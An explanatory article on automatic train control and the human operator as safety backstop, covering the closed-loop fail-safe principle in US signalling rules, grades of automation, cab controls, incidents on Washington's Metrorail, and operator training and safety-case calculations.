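# The human operator as the safety backstop for automated train control: the closed-loop principle and its limits

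## What does train-control software do, and what is left for the person in the cab?

Automatic train control is the equipment, on the train and beside the track, that keeps trains apart, limits their speed and on many lines drives them. An operator usually still sits in the cab. This person, called a driver, train operator or locomotive engineer depending on the railway, may do nearly all of the driving or almost none. Where software sets the throttle and brakes, people in the industry often describe the operator as a backstop who will step in if the automation goes wrong. How far the operator can be relied on to do that depends on what the software does and what it leaves undone.

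### Why operators cannot drive by sight alone

A train's steel wheel touches the steel rail over a patch about the size of a small coin. This contact wastes little energy, so trains are cheap to run, but it gives the brakes far less grip than a rubber tyre has on a dry road. A metro train travelling at 55 mph takes about 300 metres to stop if it slows by one metre per second every second, a reasonable rate for ordinary braking. A long freight train can need a mile or more. The operator may see only a small part of the stopping distance on a curve, in a tunnel or in fog.

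Grip also changes with the weather. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European rail research programme, describes the slippery film that crushed leaves put on the rails in autumn. Operators allow for it by braking earlier.

Railways therefore must tell the operator about track that nobody aboard can see. The traditional method divides the line into blocks, each with a signal at its entrance and a weak electric current in its rails. When a train enters a block, its wheels and axles short the circuit, a relay drops, and the signals behind the train change to red and yellow. Under the US signal rules, eCFR's *Part 236* (1968), railroads must space signals so that a train can obey a restrictive one with ordinary rather than emergency braking. An operator who drives by signals already relies on a machine for information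 about the line ahead, because the operator can see only the near part of the stopping distance.

### Protection, operation and supervision

Engineers still usually divide the functions of train control into the layers described in *Automatic Train Control*, a 1976 survey by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

Automatic train protection (ATP) prevents collisions and derailments by detecting trains, keeping them apart, blocking conflicting routes at junctions and braking any train that goes too fast. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, regulating its speed and stopping it at stations, and on some lines also works the doors. Automatic train supervision manages the whole service by choosing routes, dispatching trains and adjusting them to the timetable. Protection overrides the other two. Many newer metros use communications-based train control, which locates trains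 by radio and on-board positioning. In the standard for it from IEEE (2025), an engineering standards body, protection is the core, and operation and supervision are optional.

Designers apply the closed-loop principle to protection, a stricter rule than they apply to the rest of the train-control software. Under this principle, a train may move only while the equipment is verifying every condition for safe movement. A fault in the operation layer may delay the train or make the ride uncomfortable, but a fault in protection must leave the train stopped or braking.

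The 1976 list of protection functions includes one unlike the others, surveillance of the track ahead, which means noticing what is on or near the line. Track circuits detect trains but not cars, fallen trees or people, and on most railways the operator still does this part of protection.

### One trip between two stations

On a metro line where software drives and an operator supervises, the supervision layer chooses a train's route and departure time. At the platform, the operator checks that it is safe to close the doors, then closes them. The train can leave once interlocks confirm that the doors are shut and the protection layer is sending it a speed command above zero.

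Turner (1978), in *Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control*, describes how speed commands reached trains on San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit, one of the first metros to automate on this scale. The running rails carried three six-digit binary codes per second, each representing one of eight speeds between 0 and 80 mph. The train's receiver accepted a code only if two in a row matched. A single wrong digit cleared the command and left the train without one for two-thirds of a second.

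Within that limit, operation sets the throttle by comparing the commanded speed with the actual speed and requesting power or braking according to the difference. Supervision can lower the target speed slightly to keep the train on schedule, and a separate circuit limits how abruptly the power changes, for passenger comfort. The motors receive the lowest of these requests.

Suppose another train has stopped ahead. The track circuits detect it, and the protection system lowers the speed command in the blocks behind it, eventually to zero. The operation system should slow the train to match. If it does not, the protection system can apply the brakes independently. On the San Francisco trains, four detectors checked for overspeed, and any one of them could cut the power. An energised wire held the full service brake off, so losing the signal applied the brake. In slippery conditions, the protection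 system also enforced a 25 per cent cut in speed. When a person is driving under this kind of protection, the equipment typically sounds a warning first and allows the operator two or three seconds to start braking. If the operator does not brake in time, the equipment stops the train, and the operator cannot cancel the stop.

Operation alone handles the station stop. A trackside marker some distance before the platform starts a planned curve of speed against distance, and further markers correct the curve for wheel slip or slide. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the US capital's Metrorail, brought automatic operation back to its Red Line in December 2024. By early April, according to WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update*, trains had made 674,249 automatic stops and stopped at the right mark 99.97 per cent of the time, which leaves about 200 overruns.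 WMATA attributed a cluster of 46 at one station to railcars that falsely registered a trackside marker, and said the fault had no connection with protection. The overruns were a nuisance, but protection was still keeping the trains away from each other.

If the operation layer commands too much speed, the protection layer brakes the train. But if the protection layer sends a speed command it should not have sent, the operation layer will follow it, and on many lines the only remaining check is the operator.

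### Grades of automation

A railway line's grade of automation (GoA) describes how much of this is automated. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets out the scale in its standard for urban rail (IEC, 2025). The table follows the version in a brochure from the engineering consultancy SYSTRA, *The partner you can trust to build your automated metro* (2023).

| Grade | Throttle and brakes | Closing the doors | Watching the track |
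|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Operator, under automatic protection | Operator | Operator |
| GoA2 | Software | Operator | Operator |
| GoA3 | Software | Attendant on board | Automated system |
| GoA4 | Software | Software | Automated system |

The question of the human backstop is most pressing at GoA2, where software controls the throttle and brakes but the operator is still the only lookout.

Main-line systems are harder to place on the scale. Positive train control (PTC) is a protection system. It brakes a train that is about to exceed its authority or its speed limit and otherwise leaves the driving to the operator, which makes it GoA1. *Part 236* requires PTC on US lines where trains run at 80 mph or more, unless the regulator approves an alternative, but the rules don't cover urban metros with no connection to the national network. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is also a protection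 system, but railways can add automatic operation to it. With an operator in the cab, the combination is GoA2. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, reports that trials showed common specifications for the combination to be workable up to the highest grades.

Energy management systems on North American freight locomotives set the throttle, and in some versions the brakes, to save fuel and limit the forces between cars. When positive train control runs alongside them, the operator's role is close to that in GoA2.

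### The controls in the cab

An operator who wants to overrule the software has a few controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) labelled them on a Washington railcar for its report on a 2009 collision. A master handle controls power and ordinary service braking. A large emergency brake button, which staff call the mushroom, is within reach. One switch selects automatic or manual mode, another cuts out automatic protection, and a button stops automatic operation. On some trains the operator can also adjust the stopping point, hold the doors shut or delay departure.

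The service brake allows finer control than the emergency brake, as the operator can adjust its force and release it again. The emergency brake is meant to slow the train as quickly as possible, and either the operator or the protection system can trigger it.

In manual mode, the operator drives instead of the software, but protection stays on, so the train will still brake if it exceeds the commanded speed. The cut-out switch turns off protection itself. Designers make it easy for the operator to brake because braking makes the train safer. Cutting out protection makes it less safe, so railways put a seal on the switch and set strict rules for its use. On Washington's Metrorail, controllers must first clear a whole section of track for that one train.

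A sealed cut-out switch does not always mean that a train's automatic protection is on. *W-0389 Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025), from the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), traces a November 2024 incident to a mechanic who finished a daily test and sealed the switch in the cut-out position. Five employees in three departments then missed the error, including two operators and the controllers, whose screens showed the train's car numbers in white to indicate missing protection. On the run from the yard, with no passengers aboard, the recorder logged 48 mph where the limit was 28, and nothing intervened. The second operator noticed the error within about four minutes of leaving the terminal and reported it.

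According to the commission's summary, the train was in passenger service without protection for nearly an hour and a half. The timeline in Metrorail's attached investigation suggests that passengers rode unprotected for only about six minutes, because the first operator drove the outbound trip from the other end of the train, where protection was working. Passengers had no way to tell from the train whether protection was working.

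### Three jobs called "backstop"

People use the same word for three kinds of work, and an operator can be good at one but poorly placed to do another.

One task left to the operator is catching the software's wrong decisions. The dangerous case is an unsafe failure, in which the protection system permits a movement when the conditions for it are absent. That happened in the 2009 collision near Fort Totten station. The track circuits failed to detect a stopped train, and the train behind it received a command to run at 55 mph. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed down in the cab of the striking train, whose operator was among the nine dead. An operator in this position has only seconds to doubt a system that is nearly always right. Such failures are rare, so the evidence comes from a few accident investigations and from simulator experiments, in which researchers can stage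 the failure repeatedly.

Another task left to the person in the cab is watching for hazards that the software cannot sense. In these cases the automation is working as designed, because it was built to keep trains from hitting each other, not to detect a lorry on a level crossing. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) notes that the American system would not prevent collisions with trespassers or at road crossings, which account for the vast majority of rail-related deaths. The Sydney Trains rule *NTR 434 Automatic Train Protection (ATP) onboard equipment* also warns operators that a speed the equipment permits is not necessarily safe.

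It is open to dispute whether automation makes operators better lookouts. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) argues that operators who no longer handle the throttle can better observe the track and the train's surroundings. Dressler and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found reports of more fatigue and declining vigilance during long spells of monitoring, and of operators turning their attention from the track to the instruments. Casualty figures alone cannot settle the question, because they measure how often trains hit people and vehicles but not how often an operator's braking prevented a collision or made one less severe. Many of the recorded collisions were also impossible to prevent.

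The remaining job is running the train when the software has shut down or cannot handle the situation. There is mostly little time pressure, because the equipment falls back to a safe state. If automatic operation fails and the operator does not take over, the emergency brake stops the train, according to Dressler and colleagues. The work that follows is slow and procedural. Under Metro Trains Sydney's *Protecting rail traffic* (2025), staff on that city's driverless metro try to run a disabled train first in a restricted manual mode, then with train control bypassed. If neither works, they send a rescue train or evacuate the passengers. Washington's Metro does not use automatic operation in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, or when people are working on the line. It put every train into manual mode after the Fort Totten collision, and the whole system returned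 to automatic operation only in June 2025.

This kind of backstop works every day, and many operating records and incident reports document it. Those records also show that the possibility of human error returns when a person takes over. WMSC's *W-0430 Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) defines Metrorail's Stop and Proceed mode, which lets an operator move a train by hand when it is receiving no speed commands. In 2009, the equipment limited trains in this mode to 14 mph. The report investigates an operator who passed a red signal in September 2025. The signal was on the left of the track, as two permanent signs on the platform indicated, but the operator had forgotten this and was looking for it on the right.

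## What does the closed-loop principle require?

Automatic protection has to stop a train even when part of its own equipment has failed. Designers therefore follow the closed-loop principle, under which the train brakes if evidence that its movement is safe stops arriving.

The fullest US statement of the principle is a four-sentence paragraph in Appendix C to Part 236 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the federal signalling rules (*Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*). The Federal Railroad Administration (2010), the US rail safety regulator, took the present wording from an industry signalling manual.

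### The rule, clause by clause

The equipment must verify every necessary condition before it begins a permissive state, meaning any output that lets a train move or go faster. For example, before a junction signal turns green, the equipment needs evidence that the track ahead is empty, that the switch (the movable rails that steer the train) is locked in position, and that no other train has permission to cross the same route. If any of this evidence is missing, the signal stays red.

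The system must also keep verifying the conditions for as long as the permissive state lasts. A switch may be shut when the signal clears and work loose a minute later. For a spring-loaded switch on a main track, Part 236 requires the signals to show their most restrictive display if a switch point that should be shut is open by a quarter of an inch.

The appendix also prohibits a system from starting or continuing a permissive state merely "in the absence of detected failures". Such a system differs from a closed-loop system when information goes missing. Suppose a sensor can report that a switch is locked or unlocked, and its cable breaks. The system that checks only for failures lets the train through, because it has received no report that the switch is unlocked. A closed-loop system holds the train until it receives a report that the switch is locked. The two designs behave identically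 while the cable is intact, so years of trouble-free operation would not show which one a railway has.

Finally, a missing input, output or decision must not cause danger. If a program freezes just before ordering the brakes on, the train must brake anyway. Designers achieve this by making braking the default. The energised brake wire on the San Francisco trains worked this way, so either a failed computer or a cut wire would stop the train. Part 236 applies the same idea to signals, requiring that a burnt-out lamp not make a signal less restrictive than intended.

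One commenter on the draft rule, HCRQ/CGI, found this last requirement confusing, since everything a system does is the product of actions and decisions. It proposed adding the word "single", so that a design would have to survive the loss of only one operation or input. The Federal Railroad Administration declined. Adding "single" would have weakened the rule badly, because one power cut or radio outage can remove dozens of inputs at once. Still, the commenter had a point, because stopping a train takes physical action by the brakes, and brakes can fail.

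Taken literally, the principle leaves the operator nothing to do about the hazards the system covers. Appendix C also requires a system to operate safely "even in the absence of prescribed operator actions or procedures", so a design that is safe only if somebody presses the emergency brake does not comply.

### Who has to follow it

Designers may depart from the closed-loop principle, or any other principle in the appendix, if they document their reasons and the safeguards they have used instead. The regulator requires non-vital overlays to follow the appendix only as far as needed to meet the rule's overall safety requirements. These systems add a layer of protection to the signals and rules that crews already follow, and are not themselves built to fail safe. The positive train control systems that freight railroads were proposing in 2010 were overlays.

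Part 236 exempts unconnected urban metros, so Appendix C does not bind Washington's Metrorail. The exemption is a little odd, because the appendix takes its list of design methods from an IEEE standard written for rail transit. Metro engineers follow the same principle, but a federal inspector cannot cite them for breaching the appendix's closed-loop paragraph.

### Other things called a closed loop

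Engineers in other fields use "closed loop" for feedback control, in which a controller measures a result, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. A thermostat does this, and so does the part of a metro train's software that holds a commanded speed. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, once conflated feedback control with the closed-loop principle. Its *Standards for Development and Use of Processor-Based Signal and Train Control Systems* (2005) explained the principle as continuous comparison of a system's output with its input. Five years later the agency replaced the rule's original wording, which it had come to consider too general.

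Feedback control can work perfectly and still be dangerous. A speed controller set to 55 mph will hold that speed accurately even with a stopped train ahead, because it does not measure whether the track is clear. If its speed sensor fails and reads zero, the controller will add power, whereas under the closed-loop principle an unverified speed is a reason to cut power. A simple red-and-green signal can follow the principle completely even though it regulates nothing.

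The closed-loop principle is separate from the idea of keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person stays actively involved. The 2005 rule required designers to keep the operator "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, to guard against inattention and over-reliance. A fully attentive operator may still be on a train whose equipment permits movement without evidence, and a driverless train can follow the principle with nobody aboard.

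### How a track circuit does it

The idea predates software and appears in Part 236, which requires nearly all control circuits that affect safety to follow the closed-circuit principle. Current normally flows in such a circuit, and if the current stops for any reason, whatever the circuit controls goes to its most restrictive condition.

A track circuit is the standard example. Insulated joints separate the rails of one block from those of the next. A power source at one end of the block feeds a weak current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (a magnetic switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail. While enough current flows, the coil holds up a set of contacts that complete the wiring for the green light. When the current falls too low, the contacts drop and the signal turns red.

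A train makes the relay drop because its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and most of the current takes that easier path instead of going through the coil. A broken rail normally makes the relay drop because it interrupts the current's path, and a dead battery or a cut wire has the same effect. The circuit needs no separate detector for any of these, since each takes away current that the green light depends on.

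In an illustrative track circuit, the source supplies 1.5 volts through a 1-ohm resistor, the relay coil has a resistance of 4 ohms, and the resistance of the rails is small enough to ignore. The contacts drop when the coil current falls below 0.1 amps. On empty track the coil carries 1.5 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.3 amps, and the relay stays up. Part 236 requires the relay to drop when a path of 0.06 ohms connects dry rails. In this circuit such a path would leave about 0.02 amps in the coil, a fifth of the current needed to hold the contacts up.

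A relay's contacts drop when it loses power, but a computer that freezes may keep producing its last output, which may be a green signal. Designers therefore have to build into computer systems the safe response to failure that a relay has by construction. The Code of Federal Regulations still uses the relay as the standard, defining the most restrictive state of an electronic device as the equivalent of a track relay with no current.

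### A radio permission that expires

Radio-based systems can apply the principle with messages instead of current. Suppose a control computer sends a train a timestamped message, valid for five seconds, that permits it to run as far as a certain point. Every second, the computer rechecks its evidence about the line and sends a new permission. Each valid message restarts a timer on the train. If the timer runs out, the onboard equipment cuts the power and applies the brakes.

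As with the track circuit, failures lead to a stop. If the control computer loses its evidence that a switch is locked, it stops renewing the permission. If the computer crashes, it sends nothing. If a hill or a broken antenna blocks the radio, the message never reaches the train. In each case, the timer runs out and the train brakes without anyone sending an order to stop.

A system could instead let each permission stand until the control computer cancelled it. This would require far fewer messages, but it would violate the closed-loop principle because a cancellation could get lost, and the onboard equipment could not distinguish a lost cancellation from a clear line.

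The time mark also matters because, without it, a faulty radio that repeated an old message could keep restarting the timer, and the train would run on evidence that was minutes out of date.

US rules include an example of a permission that lapses, though it governs yard work and not the main line. A worker on the ground can drive a remote-control locomotive from a portable radio unit. The Federal Railroad Administration's locomotive rule (2012) requires the equipment to cut the power and apply the full service brake if the signal from that unit stops for a set period of at most five seconds.

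A shorter period reduces how far a train travels before its brakes begin to apply, but it also turns brief gaps in radio coverage into unnecessary stops. In five seconds, a locomotive at 15 mph, the most that newer remote-control units allow, covers about 34 metres. A metro train at 55 mph would cover about 123 metres, and designers would have to allow for that distance when spacing trains. The San Francisco trains were at the strict end, as a single wrong digit in the speed code was enough to clear the command.

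### Five ways to catch a failing computer

A well-designed relay nearly always fails by dropping, but a microprocessor can fail in more ways than anyone could list, and some of them would produce a permissive output. Appendix C therefore requires designers to use at least one of five methods for detecting failures. Under each method, a critical failure must put the system into a known safe state.

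| Method | What has to be true before the system permits movement |
|---|---|
| Design diversity and self-checking | Different software operations or hardware channels give matching results, and self-tests find no fault |
| Checked redundancy | Two or more identical units, running identical software, agree |
| N-version programming | Two or more programs, by independent teams using different tools, agree |
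| Numerical assurance | Large coded numbers that stand for the vital conditions combine to give the right value |
| Intrinsic fail-safe design | The mechanical or electrical parts are in their permissive state, and analysis has shown that their failures lead to the safe state |

Numerical assurance is probably the least familiar technique. In an ordinary program, "switch locked" may be a single binary digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and one electrical disturbance can change the 0 to a 1. Numerical assurance uses a long coded number instead. The program combines the numbers for all the necessary conditions and never makes a yes-or-no decision that a fault could flip. Only the correct final value can release the permissive output. If that value has 32 binary digits, a random error has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it.

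Relays use intrinsic fail-safe design. Engineers check the effect of every relevant failure of each component, and of the relevant combinations of failures. This is feasible for a device with a few dozen parts but not for every transistor in a modern processor, so computer-based systems rely on the other methods.

### Why two computers can agree on a wrong answer

Comparing two results catches a fault only if the fault affects just one of them. In a common-mode failure, parts that are supposed to check each other fail in the same way, so their results still match and the comparison doesn't reveal the fault.

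Two computers are much more likely to fail together if even a small fraction of their failures have a shared cause. Suppose each computer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false green in any given hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both do so in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. If one in every hundred of those failures comes from a cause that affects both computers, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A third computer exposed to the same cause would not reduce that rate.

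With checked redundancy, identical software is a shared cause of failure, since a programming error gives both units the same wrong answer. N-version programming offers some defence against this, although the two teams may work from the same specification and inherit its mistakes. Even two different computers will agree on a false green if both rely on the same faulty track circuit. Appendix C does not allow a safety analysis to assume independent failures where a common-mode failure exists.

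The same test applies to an operator whom a railway counts as a second check. If the cab display shows the speed command that the software is already following, the operator learns nothing new about the track from it. An operator who sees tail lights ahead has independent evidence. The human check's value therefore depends heavily on whether the operator can detect the danger without relying on the failed equipment.

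### The looser wording for locomotives

The sentence that the regulator removed from Part 236 in 2010 is still in its rules for locomotives. The 2005 version said that a design must require "positive action" in a prescribed manner to begin or continue operation. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Recommended Practices for Design and Safety Analysis*, Appendix F to Part 229, covers safety-critical electronic control systems on locomotives. It repeats the sentence almost word for word, with "should" in place of "must".

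Appendix F is optional, but the binding part of the 2012 locomotive rule requires railroads to establish, with a high degree of confidence, that the safety-critical functions of a new control system will operate in a fail-safe manner. The appendix explains closed-loop design in only one sentence, which leaves open who or what has to take the positive action.

One possible reading is that the product stops operating unless a circuit keeps an output energised or a computer keeps sending a signal. This is close to the principle in Part 236, but it does not require the output or signal to depend on evidence. A computer that sent a pulse every second to show that it was still running would satisfy this reading, even if nothing had verified that movement was safe.

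Perhaps the principle instead requires a person to act before the train can start or keep moving. Under the remote-control rules, the worker must already take at least two separate actions to start the locomotive, and must then reset an alertness device at least every 60 seconds or the brakes apply. These actions are decent evidence that the worker is conscious but no evidence that the track is clear, and at 15 mph the locomotive can travel about 400 metres between resets.

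The layout of Appendix F favours the equipment reading. The closed-loop sentence is in a list of criteria for the product's design, directly after the ones on modifications and software faults, while guidance about operators is in a separate part. That part names the operator where the operator is supposed to start the train. Another item in the design list says that an operator's failure to act must not prevent safe operation, but this does not settle the question, because a train that brakes when its operator does nothing is also safe.

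Neither reading matches the rule in Part 236. The action has to "either begin" operation or continue it, so a product could arguably comply by waiting for a start command and then running until it detected a fault. The 2010 wording was meant to exclude that design.

### Where the principle stops working

A system can satisfy every clause in Appendix C and still put a train in danger. The regulator accepts this. Its risk assessments use the average time a component will run before an unsafe failure, and in 2010 it remarked that the probability of such failures will rarely be zero in practice.

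The evidence that a block is empty may be false. A track relay that stays up proves that current is reaching its coil, and the system is designed to treat the block as empty when this happens. In the circuit described earlier, this becomes unreliable if rust or dirt raises the resistance between wheels and rails above 0.4 ohms. At 1 ohm, the coil would still carry about 0.17 amps, enough to hold the relay up and keep the signal green with a train standing in the block. Part 236 does not count this as a violation when rust, sand, dirt or grease is the cause, though railroads must take precautions where they know of such conditions. It also allows circuits to miss certain broken rails, such as when a metal bond carries the current around the break or stray current reaches the relay from elsewhere. The Fort Totten collision followed a broadly similar track-circuit failure.

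Designers can also leave a condition that matters out of the specification. The equipment verifies only the specified conditions, so every computer will allow operation to proceed without checking the missing one. Part 236 requires developers to check both that they built the product correctly and that they built the correct product. They must also show with a high degree of confidence that they have found and corrected all software defects. HCRQ/CGI objected that nobody could show this, but the regulator kept the requirement. The objection seems sound as far as testing goes, since a test covers only situations that somebody has thought of. The Federal Railroad Administration warned in 2012 that overlooking a path to failure can make an analysis overstate a system's safety.

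Braking is a harder problem because the equipment has to predict it. Before permitting a speed, the equipment needs to work out how far the train will travel once the brakes apply. A metro train can stop from 55 mph in 300 metres if it slows by one metre per second every second. If slippery rails cut that rate to 0.7, the train needs about 430 metres, and the extra 130 could take it into the train ahead. The equipment can verify the train's speed and position beforehand, but not the grip on rails the train has not reached.

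The calculation may also use incorrect data about the train. The Federal Railroad Administration noted in 2010 that in one freight system, the company's computers supplied the number of cars, the tonnage and the length. Those records often described the train the railroad had intended to run, which could differ from the actual train. The regulator suggested that the crew member responsible for the train's make-up enter or confirm the data.

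The closed-loop principle requires verifying all the necessary conditions, but in practice the checks cover only those for which someone has installed a sensor or written a procedure. The system has no information about some hazards. The regulator's examples include vandalism, cars left on level crossings, equipment that has rolled onto the line, and workers near the track whom nobody has told the crew about.

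The regulator conceded that these failures leave a role for people. In a footnote to the 2010 rule, it wrote that "even vital electronics sometimes fail in other than a safe mode", and that railroads then rely on the crew to back up the system, provided the crew has the information it needs to do so. An operator may well see a lorry on a crossing in daylight, but if a rusty rail prevents the system from detecting a train around the next curve, the cab display will show the same speed command as it would on an empty line.

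## What do the rules ask of the operator, and how much may a safety case rely on one?

A crew can back up a failed system only if they are alert and know what the system is doing. Appendix C to Part 236, which contains the closed-loop principle, requires a system to run safely even when the operator does nothing that the procedures prescribe. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 236*, on the design of displays and controls, requires the operator to be "in-the-loop", with active functions to perform. If the equipment is safe without the operator, it is not obvious why designers must give the operator active functions.

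### Do the two requirements conflict?

The sentence in Appendix C is narrower than the aim behind it. In 2001 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) explained that a system's design should keep human error from causing a hazard in normal operation. A commenter replied that this was impossible, and the FRA responded in its 2005 rule by referring only to the absence of specific operator actions. In 2010 HCRQ/CGI still doubted that a system could be safe when humans make errors and asked the FRA to delete the sentence, but the FRA reworded it instead.

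The sentence covers an operator who does nothing, for example by falling asleep on the approach to a red signal, but not a person who does the wrong thing, such as the mechanic who left the cut-out switch in the wrong position before the Addison Road incident.

On this reading, one design can meet both requirements. Suppose a train is nearing the end of the track it has permission to use. Appendix C requires the equipment to stop the train if the operator does nothing. Appendix E requires the equipment to show the operator what is happening and leave them something to do, such as braking before the equipment does. Appendix E also requires the operator to act before the train can run. This fits Appendix C, because a train whose operator does nothing stays where it is.

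Full automatic operation is harder to reconcile with these rules. *49 C.F.R. Subpart H* defines it as a mode that needs no outside human influence, in which the operator "may act as a passive system monitor". Appendix E reflects concern about this passive role. For fully automatic trains, the 2005 rule also requires the railroad's safety plan to identify every hazard that the operator is supposed to mitigate, so the regulator evidently expected safety to depend on the operator some of the time. The list is most sensibly read as covering hazards the equipment cannot detect, such as a lorry on a crossing, with Appendix C governing the rest. However, the agency did not make this distinction in its explanation.

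In its comments on the 2010 rule, GE wanted Appendix C to address how much a system depends on its operator for safety. The Federal Railroad Administration saw no need, replying that vital systems, meaning those built to fail safe, by definition exclude hazards from human error, and that over-reliance by operators matters only for non-vital overlays. This answer is too simple, because the agency itself admits that vital electronics sometimes fail unsafely, and operators who have trusted a vital system for years may be the least prepared when it does.

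The appendices describe two layers of protection, but they are not independent. Operators get much of their information from the equipment, and the better the equipment normally works, the less reason they have to doubt it.

### What Appendix E requires

A human factors task force within the working group on positive train control drafted the measures before the 2001 proposal. It reviewed the research and concluded that automation has both positive and negative effects on safety. According to the agency, an operator who changes from controlling a train to monitoring it becomes less alert to what the system is doing, may rely on it too heavily, and reacts less well when the system needs attention. Appendix E lists five ways to prevent these problems.

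One rule requires the operator to initiate action to operate the train. The agency reasoned that operators who must act to keep the equipment running stay involved and get plenty of practice.

The most specific measure requires the operator to remain in the loop "for at least 30 minutes at a time". The Federal Railroad Administration wanted sustained action to make operators harder to distract, and gave "management by consent rather than management by exception" as an example. Under management by consent, the software waits for the operator to approve each action it proposes, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless the operator objects. Operators who must approve each speed change at least have a reason to look at it first.

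The Federal Railroad Administration's discussion of the measure does not explain why the figure is 30 minutes rather than 10 or 60. The agency had already proposed the same figure with the same reasoning in 2001, and its 2005 discussion of Appendix E records no comments on either. Commenters focused on the demands in Appendix C, the volume of paperwork and the cost of training. The figure seems to have passed from a task force into federal regulations without anyone challenging it on the record.

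The measure is also hard to apply. It sets a minimum period of involvement but doesn't limit how long the operator may be passive afterwards. It is also unclear what counts as being in the loop. On a metro line, an operator who closes the doors and starts the train every two minutes acts 15 times in half an hour, yet may never touch the throttle. The measure's legal force is uncertain too. Designers must "consider at a minimum" the five methods, but the appendix phrases each method as something the system must do. A manufacturer could argue that it complied by considering the 30-minute minimum and choosing something else.

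The system must also give timely feedback on its automated actions, the reasons for them, and the effects of the operator's manual actions. The agency gave no separate reason for this requirement, but one is that an operator who feels the train brake without knowing why cannot tell a correct decision from a fault. Feedback helps less with an unsafe failure, because the displayed reason is based on the same false evidence as the speed command.

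The requirement for advance warning has a similar gap. The system must warn operators before they have to act, because people who are surprised by an emergency tend to overreact. It can do this when the handover is predictable, for example where the equipped track ends, but not when the equipment has an unsafe failure that it has not detected. If it had detected the failure, the train should already be braking.

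Finally, designers must even out the operator's workload. The Federal Railroad Administration explained that the system should help more when the operator is busy and less when things are quiet. Automatic driving can easily do the opposite, because it takes over on the long stretches between stops, when the operator has the least other work.

Appendix E contains dozens of smaller requirements for screens and controls. Operators should never need to remember more than three "chunks" of information at once, and more serious dangers should have more alarming warnings. Safety-critical controls must need more than one positive action to activate, like a gear lever that takes two movements to reach reverse. This last requirement seems to have received too little care. It makes sense for a switch that cuts out protection, but applied literally to an emergency brake button, it would slow down an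 action that the operator may have only seconds to take.

The appendix's measures against passive operators also bind mainly railways whose operators still drive, because Part 236 exempts metros that aren't connected to the general railroad network. Energy management software can take over the throttle on a freight locomotive, but the matching measures in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Appendix F to Part 229*, are only recommendations.

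### Training for a system that rarely fails

Displays are of little use to an operator who does not know how the system normally behaves. Under the 2005 rule, employers must analyse the tasks involved in operating, dispatching and maintaining a system, write procedures for them, and identify what people need to know beyond the basic job. The Federal Railroad Administration reasoned that unusual problems expose gaps in written instructions, and that people who understand the system are less likely to make a mistake when this happens. Employees must pass an examination and take periodic refresher training. One commenter objected to the cost and added that newly trained technicians would leave for better-paid jobs. The agency accepted that training costs money but called the claim about technicians leaving speculative.

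Operators' training must cover the onboard equipment, every notification it can give, and the response to each, which prepares them for failures that produce a notification. They must also learn to detect when the equipment is not working properly and what to do with the train when that happens. Of all the training duties, this one comes closest to what a backstop needs, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating Personnel Training* repeats it for electronic locomotive controls.

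Operators who never drive lose the skill, so the rules add a requirement for trains in full automatic operation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training specific to locomotive engineers and other operating personnel* requires operators to drive manually on an appropriate number of trips and to do at least one of the following: drive manually for a four-hour work period, spend four hours in a simulator, or use another method that the regulator approves after the railroad has consulted employees' representatives. The safety plan sets how often they must do this. Four hours of ordinary driving keeps up the skill of handling a train, which matters when the software shuts down and someone has to bring the train in, but it gives no practice in noticing a false speed command.

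Dispatchers must take part in periodic exercises or simulations of system failure. In 2005 the agency extended these drills to track workers, after a commenter pointed out that track workers could also lose the system's protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each railroad may choose the subjects, length and frequency of operators' general continuing education.

These duties appear to have changed little since. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Notices and Rulemaking Documents* lists two final rules on Part 236 from July 2025. One repealed a redundant reporting requirement, and the other, *Administrative Updates to the Rules, Standards, and Instructions*, made changes such as correcting addresses. In August 2026, Appendix E still gave the 2010 rule as its only source. A document on operators' certification from the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) followed up proposals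 that included shorter and electronic certificates.

The cab interface can change without a change in the rules. Twenty-one railroads jointly asked the Federal Railroad Administration in July 2025 to approve a new version of their positive train control software that would modify the interface.

### How a safety case counts the operator

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under Part 236, the railroad's safety plan serves as the safety case, and the 2005 rule required a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) introduced a similar safety analysis for new electronic systems on locomotives.

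The usual measure is the mean time to hazardous event, the average time a component or system runs before it fails in a way that could cause an accident. It is the inverse of the unsafe failure rate, so equipment that fails unsafely once per million operating hours has a mean time to hazardous event of a million hours.

This calculation treats people as both a source of hazards and a remedy for them. The 2005 rule requires an estimate for every human-machine interface because the Federal Railroad Administration believed that a reliable product could make a railway much less safe if it encouraged human error. The rule accepts qualitative estimates where numbers are hard to obtain. In 2010 the agency added that failures count whether they come from the equipment or from the person operating or maintaining it. Appendix F to Part 229 recommends including human factors wherever applicable, to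 give a single integrated figure. It also recommends recording every assumption about human performance in a form that can later be compared with experience.

If unsafe failures occur at rate *r* and the operator catches a fraction *p* of them in time, uncaught failures occur at rate *r*(1 − *p*). For example, a fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year runs 500,000 hours a year in total. With one unsafe failure per million hours, the fleet would have one about every two years.

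| Fraction the operator catches (*p*) | Uncaught failures | Average interval in this fleet | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per million hours | 2 years | None |
| 0.5 | 1 per 2 million hours | 4 years | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 1 per 10 million hours | 20 years | 10 times |
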